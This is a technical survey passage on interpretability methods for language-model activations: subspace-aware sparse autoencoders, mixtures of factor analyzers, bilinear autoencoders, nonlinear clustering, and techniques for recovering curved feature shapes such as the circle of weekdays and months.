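Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) developed SASA for language models in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They first give one reason why SAEs split features even when a compact group of latents is available. If two perpendicular latents span a plane, a point midway between them at distance t from the origin has coordinates of 0.71t each, which sum to 1.41t. A third latent in the direction of the point would need an activation of only t, so a penalty on the sum of activations would be smaller. They prove that, for a small enough penalty of this kind, adding any further direction within the subspace lowers the expected loss. The proof assumes the best possible activations for each input and does not cover TopK SAEs.

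In SASA, block k has an encoder E_k, which turns an activation into r coordinates, and a decoder D_k, which turns them back into a vector. A Top-s gate keeps the s blocks with the largest ‖E_k x‖. Training minimises

average ‖x − Σ D_k E_k x‖² + λ_dim Σ ‖D_k E_k‖_*,

where the first sum runs over the active blocks and the second over all blocks. The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly a block transmits one direction, so the penalty can remove directions that contribute little and let blocks of equal width end up with different ranks.

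In practice, the ranks adapt only partly. Dalili and Mahdavi trained blocks of width 10 on synthetic features with one to eight dimensions. The penalty lowered the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above the correct value of 1. For eight-dimensional features, the effective rank fell from 8.1 to 7.9. Explained variance fell from 98.3% to 97.2%.

SASA also has a recovery guarantee. Suppose the data contain one feature, spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace, with no noise. Suppose also that only one block may be active at a time, each block has width at least d, and λ_dim is between 0 and t²/d. Then every global minimum of the objective sends almost all activations to a single block, whose output spans the feature's subspace. If two blocks shared the activations, each would still receive variation in all d directions,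 so both would need a map of the whole subspace, and the nuclear norm would count it twice. The theorem doesn't cover sums of several features, which is the case that matters in a language model, or show that training reaches a global minimum.

### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. All four methods used 24,576 directions and about 120 active coordinates per token. SASA grouped its directions into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active per token.

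| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The top row shows the model's loss when it runs on reconstructions, scaled so that the original activations score 100% and zeros score 0%. SASA falls short of 100% by three to four times as much as the SAEs. Absorption occurs when an input has a feature but the feature's main latents are weak or inactive, and other latents represent it instead. The first-letter test measures absorption for the letter a word starts with, and the family test measures it for ten families such as weekdays, countries and colours. For the last row, a language model writes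 an explanation of a unit and uses it to predict which texts activate the unit. A block that covers many values of a feature may be harder to describe in one phrase.

SASA had the lowest family absorption in every setting at this dictionary size, but that test counts a whole six-dimensional block as one unit and compares it with single latents. SASA's advantage was less consistent in the first-letter test, which scores individual coordinates for every method. With 60 active coordinates, SASA scored 10.7%, worse than BatchTopK's 9.1%. Training also differed slightly, because only SASA used normalised inputs and learning-rate warm-up.

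Another test measured how well the units that detect a family also predict which member is present. One SASA block predicted the member with 86.2% accuracy, against 68.9% for up to six latents from the best SAE. The budgets were equal, but a unit qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. This rule excludes latents that each respond to a single member, such as a latent for Monday, which would be active on only about a seventh of the day-of-the-week examples. Together, such latents could identify the members very well.

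On Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with the SAE that Engels and colleagues had published. The SAE had 77 latents that responded selectively to names of months, and the 12 most important accounted for 28% of their activity. SASA had eight such blocks, and the top two accounted for 67% of theirs. SASA's representation is therefore much more compact, though it still splits the feature across several blocks. In the dominant block, the average positions of the months form a ring in calendar order.

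SASA's blocks also affect the model's output. When prompts repeated a sentence about a month and stopped just before the month's name, Mistral gave month names a total probability of 86.1%. Removing the part of the earlier activation that lay in one selected block's subspace lowered this to 40.9%, while removing the part in other blocks' subspaces left it at about 85%.

### Block width and the number of active blocks

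Larger blocks improve reconstruction when the number of active blocks is fixed, but can worsen it when the number of active coordinates is fixed. In a smaller GPT-2 dictionary with 120 active coordinates, Dalili and Mahdavi found that widening the blocks from two dimensions to eight lowered the share of predictions preserved from 99.0% to 98.4%. Sixty pairs of directions allow more combinations than 15 sets of eight. The same change lowered family absorption from 51.4% to 5.1%. With 240 active coordinates, however, blocks of six had lower absorption than blocks of eight, so no single width was best even within one layer.

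The number of active blocks also has to fit the data. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests, each input contained four features. With four active blocks, one block usually captured a whole feature, but with eight, every feature was split over several blocks. In a language model, the right number probably varies from token to token.

### Split, merged and dead blocks

Even with the correct number of active blocks, some features split across blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs that differed only in their random seed. A single block nearly always captured each line segment, sphere, helix and torus, but captured the other shapes only in some runs. Every feature was captured by a single block in at least one run. Changing the number of blocks in the dictionary did not reduce the splitting.

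A split feature nearly always occupied two blocks. These covered nearly perpendicular directions of the same feature, so either one alone would give a flattened picture of its shape. SAE latents that tile a manifold instead cover different regions of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs of blocks through training and saw both blocks begin to specialise in the feature at about the same time, become somewhat similar and then move apart. They suspect that each block is reinforced where it differs from the other, but they do not fully understand the process.

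Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, considers the blocks in order of norm and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. Two blocks that share a feature are therefore selected at different times, and each learns to reconstruct the feature alone. Once the two are similar enough, the one that has been selected over the other more often is permanently assigned the feature. On synthetic data with correlated features, this method raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 77% to 90%.

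The opposite failure is a block that holds several unrelated features. Three one-dimensional features fit exactly into a three-dimensional block, and the reconstruction loss does not discourage this. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks of this kind. One six-dimensional SASA block in GPT-2 may be a milder case. It responds to days, months, years and seasons and places them in separate regions. Dalili and Mahdavi show its months in a ring, but they fitted the projection to the calendar order, and fitting six coordinates to twelve points leaves a lot of freedom to produce one. The separability and mixture indices of Engels and colleagues would be a natural way to check such blocks.

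Mixing block sizes should reduce merging, but Jerpelea and Ananthram could not get it to work. A three-dimensional block captures more of any activation than a one-dimensional block. For an activation in a random direction, the larger block's norm is typically about √3 times as large, so large blocks are selected too often. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size overcorrects, because a three-dimensional feature that fills its block then scores only 0.58 times as much as an equally strong one-dimensional feature. Subtracting a penalty for each dimension also failed. A good assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss, but training did not reach it because moving a feature from one block to another raises the loss for a long time before lowering it.

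*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) works on vision models and uses the objects in an image to guide what each block learns. Objects are only a rough guide to concepts, because a model may also represent properties that many kinds of object share.

Blocks can also die, meaning they are never among the largest and so stop learning. Fel and colleagues train the next-largest blocks to reconstruct whatever the selected blocks missed, and found that initializing the vanilla encoder as a scaled transpose of the decoder prevented most dead blocks. SASA trains coordinates on the same task once they have been inactive for 100 training steps in GPT-2 or 1,000 in Mistral. These extra losses keep more of the dictionary in use but do not prevent splitting. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were still spread over several blocks, and they had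 to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

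## Local regions and quadratic features

Blocks and latents both represent an activation as a sum of flat pieces, each with the same meaning wherever the activation lies. Some researchers have dropped these assumptions by dividing activation space into regions with their own local directions, looking for features in products of coordinates, or clustering activations after applying a nonlinear map.

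### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Factor analysis is an old statistical model in which a few hidden factors explain most of the correlations between many measurements. It writes a data point as

x = μ + Wz + noise,

where μ is the average, the R columns of W are directions of variation, and z holds R factor values drawn from a standard normal distribution. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) uses K of these models, each centred on a different region of the space. The density of activations is then

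p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ),

where πₖ is the share of activations that come from region k, μₖ is the region's centre, N is a Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. The low-rank covariance keeps the model affordable. In Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096, a full covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries per region, while Wₖ with ten columns has 40,960.

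To read an activation, one first uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that each region produced it, then estimates its position within the region. Suppose a region in two dimensions has centre (5, 5), a single direction W = (1.2, 1.6) and a noise variance of 1 in each coordinate. The activation (8, 9) differs from the centre by (3, 4). The best estimate of z is

Wᵀ(x − μ) / (1 + WᵀW) = 10/5 = 2,

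so the local part is 2W = (2.4, 3.2), and the model treats the remaining (0.6, 0.8) as noise. With several columns in W, rotating them among themselves leaves the density unchanged, so only the subspace they span has a meaning.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, at about one third and two thirds of each model's depth. Each MFA had roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region. They initialised the centres with K-means clustering, then fitted all the parameters to 100 million activations by gradient descent.

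### What the regions contain

Some regions are narrow. One in Llama covers the token "National", and its local directions separate historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. Others are broad, such as a region for film and fiction genres. As the number of regions grew, Gemma's became mostly narrow, but most of Llama's remained broad even with 32,000 regions. Gemma's activations seem to cluster mainly by token and Llama's by theme.

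A broad feature can still occupy several regions. For example, happiness and surprise have separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Shafran and colleagues compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. A language model judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. Recovering the whole feature therefore requires grouping regions, much as one groups SAE latents that tile a manifold.

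The regions describe activations surprisingly well, given that they use little more than one centre and ten coordinates for each activation. The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error, which is comparable only within a row. K-means uses only the nearest centre.

| Layer | SAE | MFA, 32,000 regions | K-means, 32,000 centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
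| Llama, 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs had the lower error in every setting, but in their figures the largest MFA has lower error than the SAE at two of the four layers. The result for layer 8 of Llama is suspicious, because even K-means has less than a quarter of the SAE's error there. This suggests a problem with the SAE or its inputs more than an advantage of using local regions.

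They also found that people could interpret an average of 96% of each MFA reconstruction and 29% of each SAE reconstruction, with each part weighted by its length. The comparison covers only 50 activations per method and favours large parts with general descriptions. Each MFA reconstruction has only two parts, and a theme such as "movies" will fit nearly any text that falls in the movie region.

### Localization and steering

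A localization benchmark tests whether changing one part of an activation changes one chosen property of the model's answer. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks, one about the continent, country or language associated with a place and the other about the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. They applied desiderata-based masking (DBM), which uses labels to learn which parts of a representation to change, to the MFA's centres and local directions. Labels therefore guide the choice of parts, although the MFA itself is trained without them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its subspace from labels.

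| Model and property | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM alone | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
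| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE on all eight rows and slightly beats DAS on continents, but it is far behind DAS on answer position. For this comparison, Shafran and colleagues fitted new MFAs with 25 to 250 regions to the benchmark's own training data, instead of using the large MFAs trained on general text, and reported the best settings. Some of the lead over the SAEs probably comes from this closer fit.

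On Gemma, using only the region centres barely changed the scores for continent, language and country, but lowered the score for answer position from 80% to 39%. So the first three properties depend mainly on which region an activation is in, while answer position also depends on where the activation lies within that region.

For steering, they moved an activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

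x → (1 − α)x + αμₖ, with α between 0 and 1.

They steered towards randomly chosen regions after the prompt "I think that", and a language model scored the text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's description. The median score was about twice that of SAE latents on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. In a separate test, the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.12 when they added a multiple of the centre to the activation instead of moving the activation towards the centre.

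Each method steered towards its own concepts, and steering towards a broad theme is easier than steering towards a specific one, so the scores partly reflect which concepts each method had found. Prompting and ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, beat both MFAs and SAEs.

### One region for several features

A mixture assumes that one region produced each activation, but a language model usually represents several features at once. Suppose one feature adds (1, 0) to the activation, another adds (0, 1), and the mixture has a region centred at each of these points. When both features are present, the activation is (1, 1). The mixture reconstructs it as an average of the two centres, with weights that sum to 1, so the reconstruction lies on the line between them and cannot reach (1, 1). Fel and colleagues point out that the weights express uncertainty about which region is responsible, not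 the presence of several features.

The mixture could have a third region for (1, 1), but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 1,000 features and four active at a time, there are about 41 billion combinations. This is why the MFA scored only 0.38 on Fel and colleagues' synthetic sums of manifolds. When they kept its subspaces but summed the contributions of several, the score rose to 0.88, so the MFA had found good subspaces but had no way to combine them. Fel and colleagues call this change a heuristic because the resulting method no longer corresponds to a coherent model of how the data arise.

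The objection may matter less in a language model if the token or the theme accounts for most of an activation's position. The local directions can then represent some of the other features. But a feature such as sentiment would need a local direction in every region where it varies, and the mixture does not link these directions. Activations from text unlike the training corpus may also fall where no region fits well.

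### Reconstructing products of coordinates

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, keep the sparse sum but apply it to the matrix xxᵀ instead of to x. This matrix contains the product of every pair of coordinates. The quadratic representation hypothesis is that

xxᵀ = Σ zᵢWᵢ, with only a few of the zᵢ active,

where each Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix. Dooms and colleagues treat it as a working assumption, just as SAEs assume sparse sums of directions.

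A bilinear autoencoder uses the same matrices to encode and decode. Its units are quadratic latents, with values

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx.

For a model with 1,024 dimensions, xxᵀ has about a million entries, so storing it for every token would be expensive. Expanding the squared error avoids this:

‖Σ zᵢWᵢ − xxᵀ‖² = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴.

Here Kᵢⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries in Wᵢ and Wⱼ, so the calculation needs only x, z and K.

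Training also penalises latents whose values are spread evenly over many tokens. The penalty is lowest when a latent stays near one value on most tokens and departs from it on a few. Unlike TopK, it doesn't limit how many latents are active on a single token.

### A slab, an ellipse and a hyperbola

In two dimensions, three simple choices of W show the shapes that a quadratic latent can detect:

- W = diag(1, 0) gives z = x₁². The points where z is below 1 form a slab between the lines x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1. The value is high far from the slab on either side.
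- W = diag(1, 4) gives z = x₁² + 4x₂². The points where z = 4 form an ellipse that reaches 2 on the first axis and 1 on the second.
- W = diag(1, −1) gives z = x₁² − x₂². The points where z = 1 form a hyperbola with one branch through (1, 0) and another through (−1, 0). A high value means that the first direction is strongly present and the second is not.

| Point | Slab: x₁² | Ellipse: x₁² + 4x₂² | Hyperbola: x₁² − x₂² |
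|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| (−2, −1) | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 17 | −3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | −1 |

In more dimensions, these shapes become ellipsoids, hyperboloids and slabs between parallel hyperplanes. The eigenvectors of W give their axes and the eigenvalues give their proportions, so one can work out a latent's geometry from its weights without running the model on any text.

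For the idealised circle of days, W = diag(1, 1) gives a value of 1 for every day and 0 at the origin. One quadratic latent can therefore respond to exactly the inputs that mention a day, which a single ReLU latent in this plane cannot do. The value equals the squared norm of a two-dimensional block, so it shows that a day is present but not which one.

Dooms and colleagues compare three versions. In the atomic version, each W has the form wwᵀ and uses one direction, so it can detect only slabs. In the composite version, each W combines a few such matrices from a shared set, which allows low-dimensional ellipsoids and hyperboloids. In the unrestricted quadratic version, each W can combine all the matrices in the set.

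### Reconstruction and stability

They trained these autoencoders on even-numbered layers of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, with 8,192 latents and a shared set of 16,384 directions. A composite latent could use about 16 of these directions on average. The unrestricted version had the lowest reconstruction error at every layer tested, followed by the composite and then the atomic version. Results on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this, although errors on Llama were much larger.

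The ordering alone is weak evidence for curved features, because more flexible versions should fit better anyway. The number of dimensions each composite latent uses is more informative. Five dimensions capture most of the typical latent, and many latents are close to one-dimensional. Some have clear multidimensional structure, such as one that places uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Unrestricted latents usually spread over many dimensions, so low-dimensional geometry appeared only when the architecture required it.

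Dooms and colleagues also compared the bilinear autoencoders with a TopK SAE that had 32 active latents. Errors in x and xxᵀ are not directly comparable, so they converted the SAE's error in x to an error in xxᵀ. If x and its reconstruction both have length 1 and their squared distance is s, the squared error in xxᵀ is 2s − s²/2, so an error of 10% becomes 19.5%. After this conversion, the bilinear autoencoders had lower error than the SAE at most layers. However, they were trained to minimize the error in xxᵀ used for this comparison, whereas the SAE was trained to reconstruct x.

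A bilinear reconstruction is also harder to use because it is a matrix that need not equal yyᵀ for any vector y. One cannot simply put it back into the language model to test whether the model still works. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests of the latents to future work.

The clearest finding is that the overall spaces the autoencoders reconstructed were more stable than their individual latents. When two autoencoders differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, their individual latents agreed by 15% to 50% after the best one-to-one matching, while the overall spaces agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. Overall agreement also remained high between atomic, composite and unrestricted versions.

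These spaces consist of symmetric matrices, and for Qwen the full space has 524,800 dimensions. Two random subspaces with 8,192 dimensions would overlap by less than 2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the agreement. But the agreement does not show that the shared space divides into meaningful parts. Principal component analysis can also find a stable subspace whose individual axes have no clear meaning.

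### Losing the sign

Using products makes x and −x indistinguishable, since (−x)(−x)ᵀ = xxᵀ. In the table above, (2, 1) and (−2, −1) have the same value for every shape. This is useful if both directions along a line represent the same feature, because an SAE would need two latents for them, but harmful if they represent opposites.

Quadratic latents confined to a plane cannot distinguish opposite points on a circle, so their effect on a cycle depends on its length. Twelve evenly spaced months form six opposite pairs, so the latents cannot distinguish January from July. No two of seven evenly spaced days are exactly opposite, so all seven remain distinct, but the products double the angles and change the order to Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Projecting the original activations onto the plane restores the usual order, so the loss affects the latents' values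 and not the subspace.

The sign ambiguity also applies only to flipping the whole activation. If the first coordinate is always 3 and the second is s, the matrix contains the product 3s, which changes sign with s. A latent with z = x₁x₂ can therefore distinguish positive from negative values of s. Quadratic latents could recover signs this way where real activations share a large constant component.

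Dooms and colleagues also prove that atomic latents are far more selective than linear ones on random high-dimensional activations. This result depends on applying the same threshold to a projection and its square. For a vector of length 1, the square exceeds 0.5 only when the projection exceeds about 0.71 in absolute value, so the same threshold is stricter for the quadratic latent.

### Clustering after a nonlinear embedding

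In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) clustered token activations without using a dictionary. They took 100,000 token activations per layer, scaled each one to length 1 and reduced them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep each point close to its original neighbours. They then used HDBSCAN to find dense clusters of at least 50 tokens and treated the remaining tokens as noise. They ran this on nine versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Tulu 3.

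One way to compare two layers or models is to check whether pairs of tokens that share a cluster in one also share a cluster in the other. This doesn't require matching coordinates or clusters. The score is 1 if the two clusterings agree on every pair. Clusterings from Qwen models of different sizes agreed strongly at similar relative depths, while those from Llama and Qwen agreed only weakly. Across the successive training stages of Tulu 3, the clustering changed most during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after the base model.

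Specht and colleagues also clustered English and Mandarin activations together and measured how much translated sentences overlapped in their clusters. Randomly paired sentences provide a baseline:

| Model | Translations | Random pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
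| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

Random pairs overlap nearly as much as translated pairs, so translation doesn't explain most of the overlap. The differences between translated and random pairs suggest that Qwen shares more between the two languages than Llama does, and that GPT-2 shares almost nothing. The difference is slightly smaller in larger Qwen models.

The clusters covered a median of 45% of the tokens, and HDBSCAN treated the rest as noise. Coverage fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in late ones. The clusters were only moderately well separated, with a median score of 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1.

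UMAP also distorts distances. In early layers, the typical error in the distance between two tokens was 10 to 12 times the average original distance, falling to 3 or 4 times in late layers. Part of this may be a harmless change of scale, since multiplying every distance by 11 would give an error of at least 10 times the average original distance without changing any shape. But UMAP can also stretch sparse areas and compress others. HDBSCAN defines clusters by density, so some cluster boundaries could come from UMAP rather than from the language model.

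Specht and colleagues call their clusters concept manifolds, but membership in a cluster doesn't determine the order of points inside it. A nonlinear embedding also doesn't give a direction or subspace in the original space to patch, so testing whether the model uses a cluster would require another method.

### What each assumption would show about the days of the week

The same feature can look quite different under these three assumptions. For the days of the week, an investigator should expect roughly the following:

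| Method | Likely to reveal | Likely to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Regions of day names, with the order of the week in the local coordinates if one region covers all seven | The same feature at later tokens, where other information places the activation in a different region |
| Bilinear autoencoder | The plane containing the days, even when other features are active | Which day it is, until someone projects the activation onto the plane |
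| UMAP and HDBSCAN | One cluster of day names, or a separate cluster for each day | The plane, the order of the days and any uses left as noise |

A mixture is therefore most useful for finding distinctions that matter in only one context, such as the different uses of "National". Quadratic latents are better suited to features that appear in many contexts and combine with others. Nonlinear clustering is more useful for comparing models than for finding a subspace within one model, and its results need checking with other embedding settings.

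## Finding the shape of a feature inside its subspace

A method can find the right plane for the days of the week without showing whether the days form a circle, an arc or seven unrelated points within it. To find the shape, researchers usually average the activations for each value, reduce the averages to a few coordinates, fit a curve or surface through them and compare it with other shapes. Nearly all of this work uses labels, even when an unsupervised method found the subspace.

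### From activations to a curve

The average activation over all inputs that share a value z is that value's centroid. If an activation is the sum of the feature's own point, φ(z), and everything else the model represents, then

centroid(z) = φ(z) + the average of everything else, given z.

If everything else is independent of z, its average is the same for every value of z, so the centroids have the shape of the feature, shifted by a constant. Otherwise, other features distort the shape. For example, if most of the sentences about Saturday were about sport, the Saturday centroid would include a contribution from sport.

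Principal component analysis (PCA) then gives each centroid a few coordinates, and a spline (a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces) joins them. With tᵢ as the label of value i and cᵢ as its centroid, the curve γ minimises

Σ ‖cᵢ − γ(tᵢ)‖² + λ ∫ ‖γ″(t)‖² dt.

The second term penalises bending, so a larger λ gives a smoother curve that passes farther from the centroids. A cyclic feature needs a closed curve, and a feature with two labels, such as latitude and longitude, needs a surface. One can assign a new activation to the nearest point on the curve. The method uses labels first to group the activations and then to set the order and spacing of the values along the curve.

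Researchers often estimate the dimension of the enclosing space by counting how many principal components explain 90% of the variance among the centroids. One can estimate the intrinsic dimension by counting neighbours, but this requires many more than seven values. Doubling the radius of a small neighbourhood doubles the number of points in it on a curve and quadruples it on a surface.

### The days of the week from their similarities

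Suppose the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the cycle: 1 for a day and itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. In the 7 × 7 matrix of similarities, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves, and a wave with k cycles per week has the eigenvalue

λₖ = 1 + 2[0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.2 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7)].

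| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance around the mean | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | None | None |
| 1 | 1.48, twice | 70% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.50, twice | 24% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.12, twice | 6% | 0.19 |

The wave with no cycles is constant, so subtracting the mean removes it. The others come in pairs because a sine and a cosine of the same frequency share an eigenvalue. The coordinates of the days are these waves multiplied by the square roots of their eigenvalues. The first pair places day j at

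0.65 × (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)),

which is a circle in calendar order. The second pair goes around twice, so it does not keep the days in calendar order.

A plot of the first two components would therefore show a perfect circle but leave out 30% of the variance. The whole shape is a closed loop that bends through six dimensions, like the one for curve orientations in InceptionV1, and capturing 90% of the variance takes four components. Something similar happens in a real language model, Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues had found circles for days and months. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) replotted these circles and found that both also bend along a third component, which the original plots did not show.

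### Where the similarities come from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such patterns to how often words appear near each other. They compare the probability Pᵢⱼ that words i and j occur close together with the probability PᵢPⱼ expected by chance:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The similarities in the example would arise if each day's name occurred near itself 3 times as often as chance, and near the names of days one, two and three days away 1.86, 1.22 and 1.11 times as often. Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of M, scaled as above, so if co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two values, the embeddings must consist of waves. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence between months depends mostly on the time between them, and the predicted curves closely match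 word embeddings and the internal representations of a language model.

A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, also gives waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles. Slower waves have larger eigenvalues, so the first two components form an open arc and later ones add ripples to it.

The circle of months does not depend on the months occurring near each other. Karkada and colleagues deleted all month-month entries from M and still recovered the months in order from 1,000-dimensional embeddings of 25,000 words. They left out "May" because it has other meanings. They attribute the result to the many other words that are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", which helps place both months in the order. A handful of seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

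*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, for example, how often chords occur together barely changes when every chord moves up by the same interval or when major and minor chords swap places by inversion. The theory then predicts the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords in music theory, and the predicted positions match the embeddings with a cosine of 0.98. In a small transformer trained on chord sequences, the cosine was 0.91. But that prediction came from similarities between the activations themselves, so the result shows symmetry in the transformer but doesn't establish that the symmetry came from the text.

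The proofs cover word embeddings, not language models, which also use context. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer. Word statistics alone cannot explain this change.

### Distance along the curve

In the weekday example, the straight-line distance between two days hardly grows once they are more than two days apart. Activations of length 1 with similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, which gives 0.89 for neighbouring days, 1.26 for days two apart and 1.34 for days three apart. The distance along the curve, found by adding the distances between neighbouring days, is 0.89, 1.79 and 2.68, so it is proportional to the number of days.

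Modell and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the cosine similarity between the activations for two feature values at distance d is g(d²), where g is smooth and decreasing. This only has to hold for nearby values. The squared distance between the two activations is then about −2g′(0)d², so a small step in the feature corresponds to a step √(−2g′(0)) times as long on the manifold. Lengths along the manifold are sums of these steps, so they are proportional to lengths in the feature.

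To estimate these lengths, they link each activation to its nearest neighbours and measure the shortest route through the links. This step needs no labels. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small, the order along the route matched the calendar almost perfectly (a rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were spaced farther apart. With log(2019 − year) as the label, the correlation between route lengths and label distances was 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the logarithm after seeing the linear scale fail on the same data, but they did not tune the value 2019, which is the year GPT-2 was released.

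The weak point is the graph of neighbours, because one false link across a gap creates a shortcut that can make many of the distances wrong. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. When the distances are reliable, they can also reflect differences in the model's outputs. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along weekday and month curves correlate strongly with differences in what the model predicts.

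### Comparing rival shapes

A plot that looks like a circle doesn't rule out other shapes. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to score several candidates on the same activations. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) has four steps:

1. Choose a shape and calculate the distance dᵢⱼ that it implies between every pair of labels. On a circle of radius 1, Monday is 0.87 from both Tuesday and Sunday. On a line, it is six times as far from Sunday as from Tuesday.
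2. Use ordinary multi-dimensional scaling to find points with those distances.
3. Fit a linear map W from the activations to these points, with a small penalty on large weights.
4. Apply W to held-out activations and measure the stress:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

Testing the fit on held-out activations is essential because Tiblias and colleagues used at most 500 activations per task, each with over 2,000 coordinates. With so many fewer activations than coordinates, a linear map can send the activations almost anywhere, so nearly any shape would fit the training data.

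Each prompt describes what three people did and when, and ends with a question such as who did it first. The table gives −log S for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where higher is better. A score of 2.3 means S is about 0.1.

| Shape | Dates in the year | Durations | Events of 1900–2000 | Season of a date | Warm or cold month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 6.31 | 6.31 |
| Logarithmic line | 1.23 | **2.94** | 1.74 | 6.23 | 6.31 |
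| Semicircle | 2.15 | 2.10 | **1.99** | 6.55 | 6.31 |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 1.96 | 2.35 | 1.92 | 6.43 | 6.31 |
| Circle | **2.27** | 1.87 | 1.71 | 6.52 | 0.00 |
| Circle with discrete steps | 2.21 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 2.92 | 6.31 |
| Equidistant clusters | 0.46 | 1.16 | 0.58 | **6.85** | 6.31 |

The best-fitting shapes make sense, and the same shape usually fit best in other models. The shape also depends on the question. With the same dates in the prompt, the representations form a circle when the model must say who was first and four clusters when it must find the person whose date falls in a particular season.

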